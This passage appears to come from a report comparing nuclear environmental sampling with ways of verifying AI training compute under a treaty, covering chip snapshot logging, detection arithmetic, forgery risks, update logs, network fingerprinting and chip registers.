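| Records of utilities, sellers and network firms | As long as the firm keeps them | Scale and timing | Not without the firm or the state | Yes, with their help |
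| Weights | As long as a copy exists | Ancestry and some of the data | Yes, except copies that others hold | Hard to invent but easy to copy |

Deleted data and weights can be very specific evidence, but the operator can erase them. Other firms' records are harder to remove but much less specific. None of these candidates is both specific and hard to remove, as the particles collected in environmental sampling are.

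Enrichment leaves residues worth sampling because it changes the ratio of isotopes in uranium, and the grains that escape keep the new ratio. Even a tiny grain contains billions of atoms, so it is a fair sample of the batch it came from. Computation only rearranges information. Training changes the electric charge in a memory cell but not the silicon, and writing a new value destroys the old one. An inspector can learn nothing from a single weight, because it is one number among billions. Heat is the only thing a computer must release, and it holds no record of the calculation once it has mixed with the surrounding air.

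Baker's doubt therefore seems right for an inspector who arrives without a prior arrangement. A chip bears much weaker traces of its past work than a centrifuge does of the gas it has held, which marks even the plastic in the pipe joints. But a computer can record its own history with little overhead as it works, so an agreement could require its owner to create a residue this way.

### Making a record on purpose

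Shavit proposed that chips should regularly save evidence of what they are doing. His scheme relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same code. The scheme would work as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage.
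2. The chip calculates a hash of that snapshot and keeps it where the owner cannot change it, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of the training, with the data, the settings and weights saved along the way.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The owner brings the matching snapshots and transcript to a group of computers that both sides trust. These repeat short stretches of the training and check that they lead to the recorded weights.

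The snapshots come at random times because an owner who knew when the next one was due could swap in false weights just beforehand. The trusted computers have no outside connection, so inspectors can learn whether the run broke a rule without seeing the data or the model.

The number of chips to inspect follows from the same reasoning as the number of random air samples needed to find a krypton plume. Let H be the operations in the prohibited part of a run, a the operations one chip performs in a day, T the length of both the run and the inspection period in days, and C the number of chips the owner has. The share of chips involved is

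q = H / (a × T × C)

If each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, a chip that took part has at least one with probability 1 − e^(−fT). To catch the run with probability P, inspectors need to examine

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−fT)))

chips in each period. Suppose that the limit is 10²⁵ operations and that an owner of 100,000 H100s goes on for another 10²⁵ over 30 days. This second part would occupy about 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of the total. With one snapshot every ten days, 95% of those chips would have recorded it, so each chip inspected has a 3.7% chance of exposing the run. A 90% chance of detection requires 62 chips a month.

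Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that they would require 232,000 inspections a year. He thought one inspector could do at least 1,000 a year, so the work would take about 232 people. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, which would roughly double the work if those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

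Compulsory records also make a missing trace more informative. A clean swipe from a demolished building proves almost nothing, but an owner who cannot produce required snapshots has broken a rule, whatever the chips were doing. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

### Whether the record can be trusted

The main danger is forgery rather than cleaning. Small differences in hardware make two otherwise identical training runs drift apart, so inspectors must accept an approximate match, which leaves some room for forgery. Shavit says that researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the replay test, and he leaves the design of a reliable one as an open problem. A reliable test would have to withstand an owner willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run.

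Chips also do other work, such as climate simulation, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish it from training a model. Some chips would have to be exempt from saving snapshots until someone solved this problem.

Chip security is another weak point. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 flaws that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. They expect that logging built into AI chips will remain possible to circumvent unless there is a major effort to secure it, which might include replacing millions of chips. They suggest adding separate devices to existing hardware to record the chips' power use or the traffic between them. The computation would have to be inferred from these outside measurements, which might miss a small undeclared share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a related design, in which a separate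 processor sits with the chip in a sealed enclosure and wipes its secret keys if somebody breaks in.

Newer work has tried to reduce the number of records a developer must keep. For a model with 100 layers and a million steps, recording the state of every layer at every step would take 100 million records. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes saving states only at the edges of blocks of layers and steps. An auditor can recompute everything inside a block from the states saved at its edges.

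Liu and Sharma built a system that records every update to a model's weights. It projects the weights onto a fixed set of directions, hashes the result and adds it to a signed chain in which every entry depends on the one before, so changing an old entry would break the chain. The projection would reveal a change confined to a few weights, so a cheat would have to alter many. The system also replays some updates at random. If it replayed 1% of them, a single false update would escape detection 99% of the time, but 500 false updates would all escape only 0.7% of the time.

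Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In a reference run with a model of about 2 billion weights, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Most of the treaty proposals lack such measurements. But the model was small, and a delay of up to 19% would be expensive in a run costing many millions of dollars. Shavit thought that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than 20%. The practical version also assumes that nobody can extract or imitate the scrambled program that signs the records, which is a bold assumption when the opponent is a state. Liu and Sharma designed the system mainly to help scientists trust one another's published results.

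*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that does not rely on the chips. Inspectors would hash and timestamp all network traffic between a data centre and the outside world, and the owner would later have to show that the declared work accounted for it. Inspectors would also need to watch the doors, because someone could carry data out on a disk.

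A deliberate record also lasts only as long as the rules require. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners might keep sensitive data for only a few days to protect privacy, especially when inspectors have found no discrepancy. By contrast, dust at Varamin still provided evidence after 16 years, although nobody had planned to preserve it.

### Registering the chips

All these records come from chips inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart would therefore begin by locating the chips and tracking them throughout their lifetime. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect and which developers can increasingly link together to train one model. Inspectors could start at the factory, count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. On this view, a register makes sampling unnecessary, because a state with no unregistered chips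 could not conduct a secret run.

The argument is stronger for chips than for uranium, which is present in ordinary soil and mined in many countries. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential printing machines. Tracking new chips from so few factories looks feasible.

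However, a register covers only what inspectors know about, a weakness that safeguards also had before the 1990s. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals, including those of Wasil, Baker, and Scher and Thiergart, and concluded that they focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones.

They cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large ones. A secret run with 1,300 chips would need about one in 3,500 of the 4.5 million, and would probably use too little power for satellites to detect.

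Koopmanschap and Barten reply that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. Shavit also expects old, untracked chips to matter less as faster ones replace them. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a smaller hidden stock would be enough to achieve it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of such an agreement to fail.

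Baker and colleagues propose filling some of the gap with whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Such tips also led the IAEA to many of its sites, where dust samples could confirm or weaken the suspicion. At Turquzabad, the containers were gone before inspectors arrived, but the ground still held uranium. If a tip led inspectors to a hall whose owner had already removed the chips, they might find heavy cables and cooling pipes. These would show that something large had run there, but not what it had computed.
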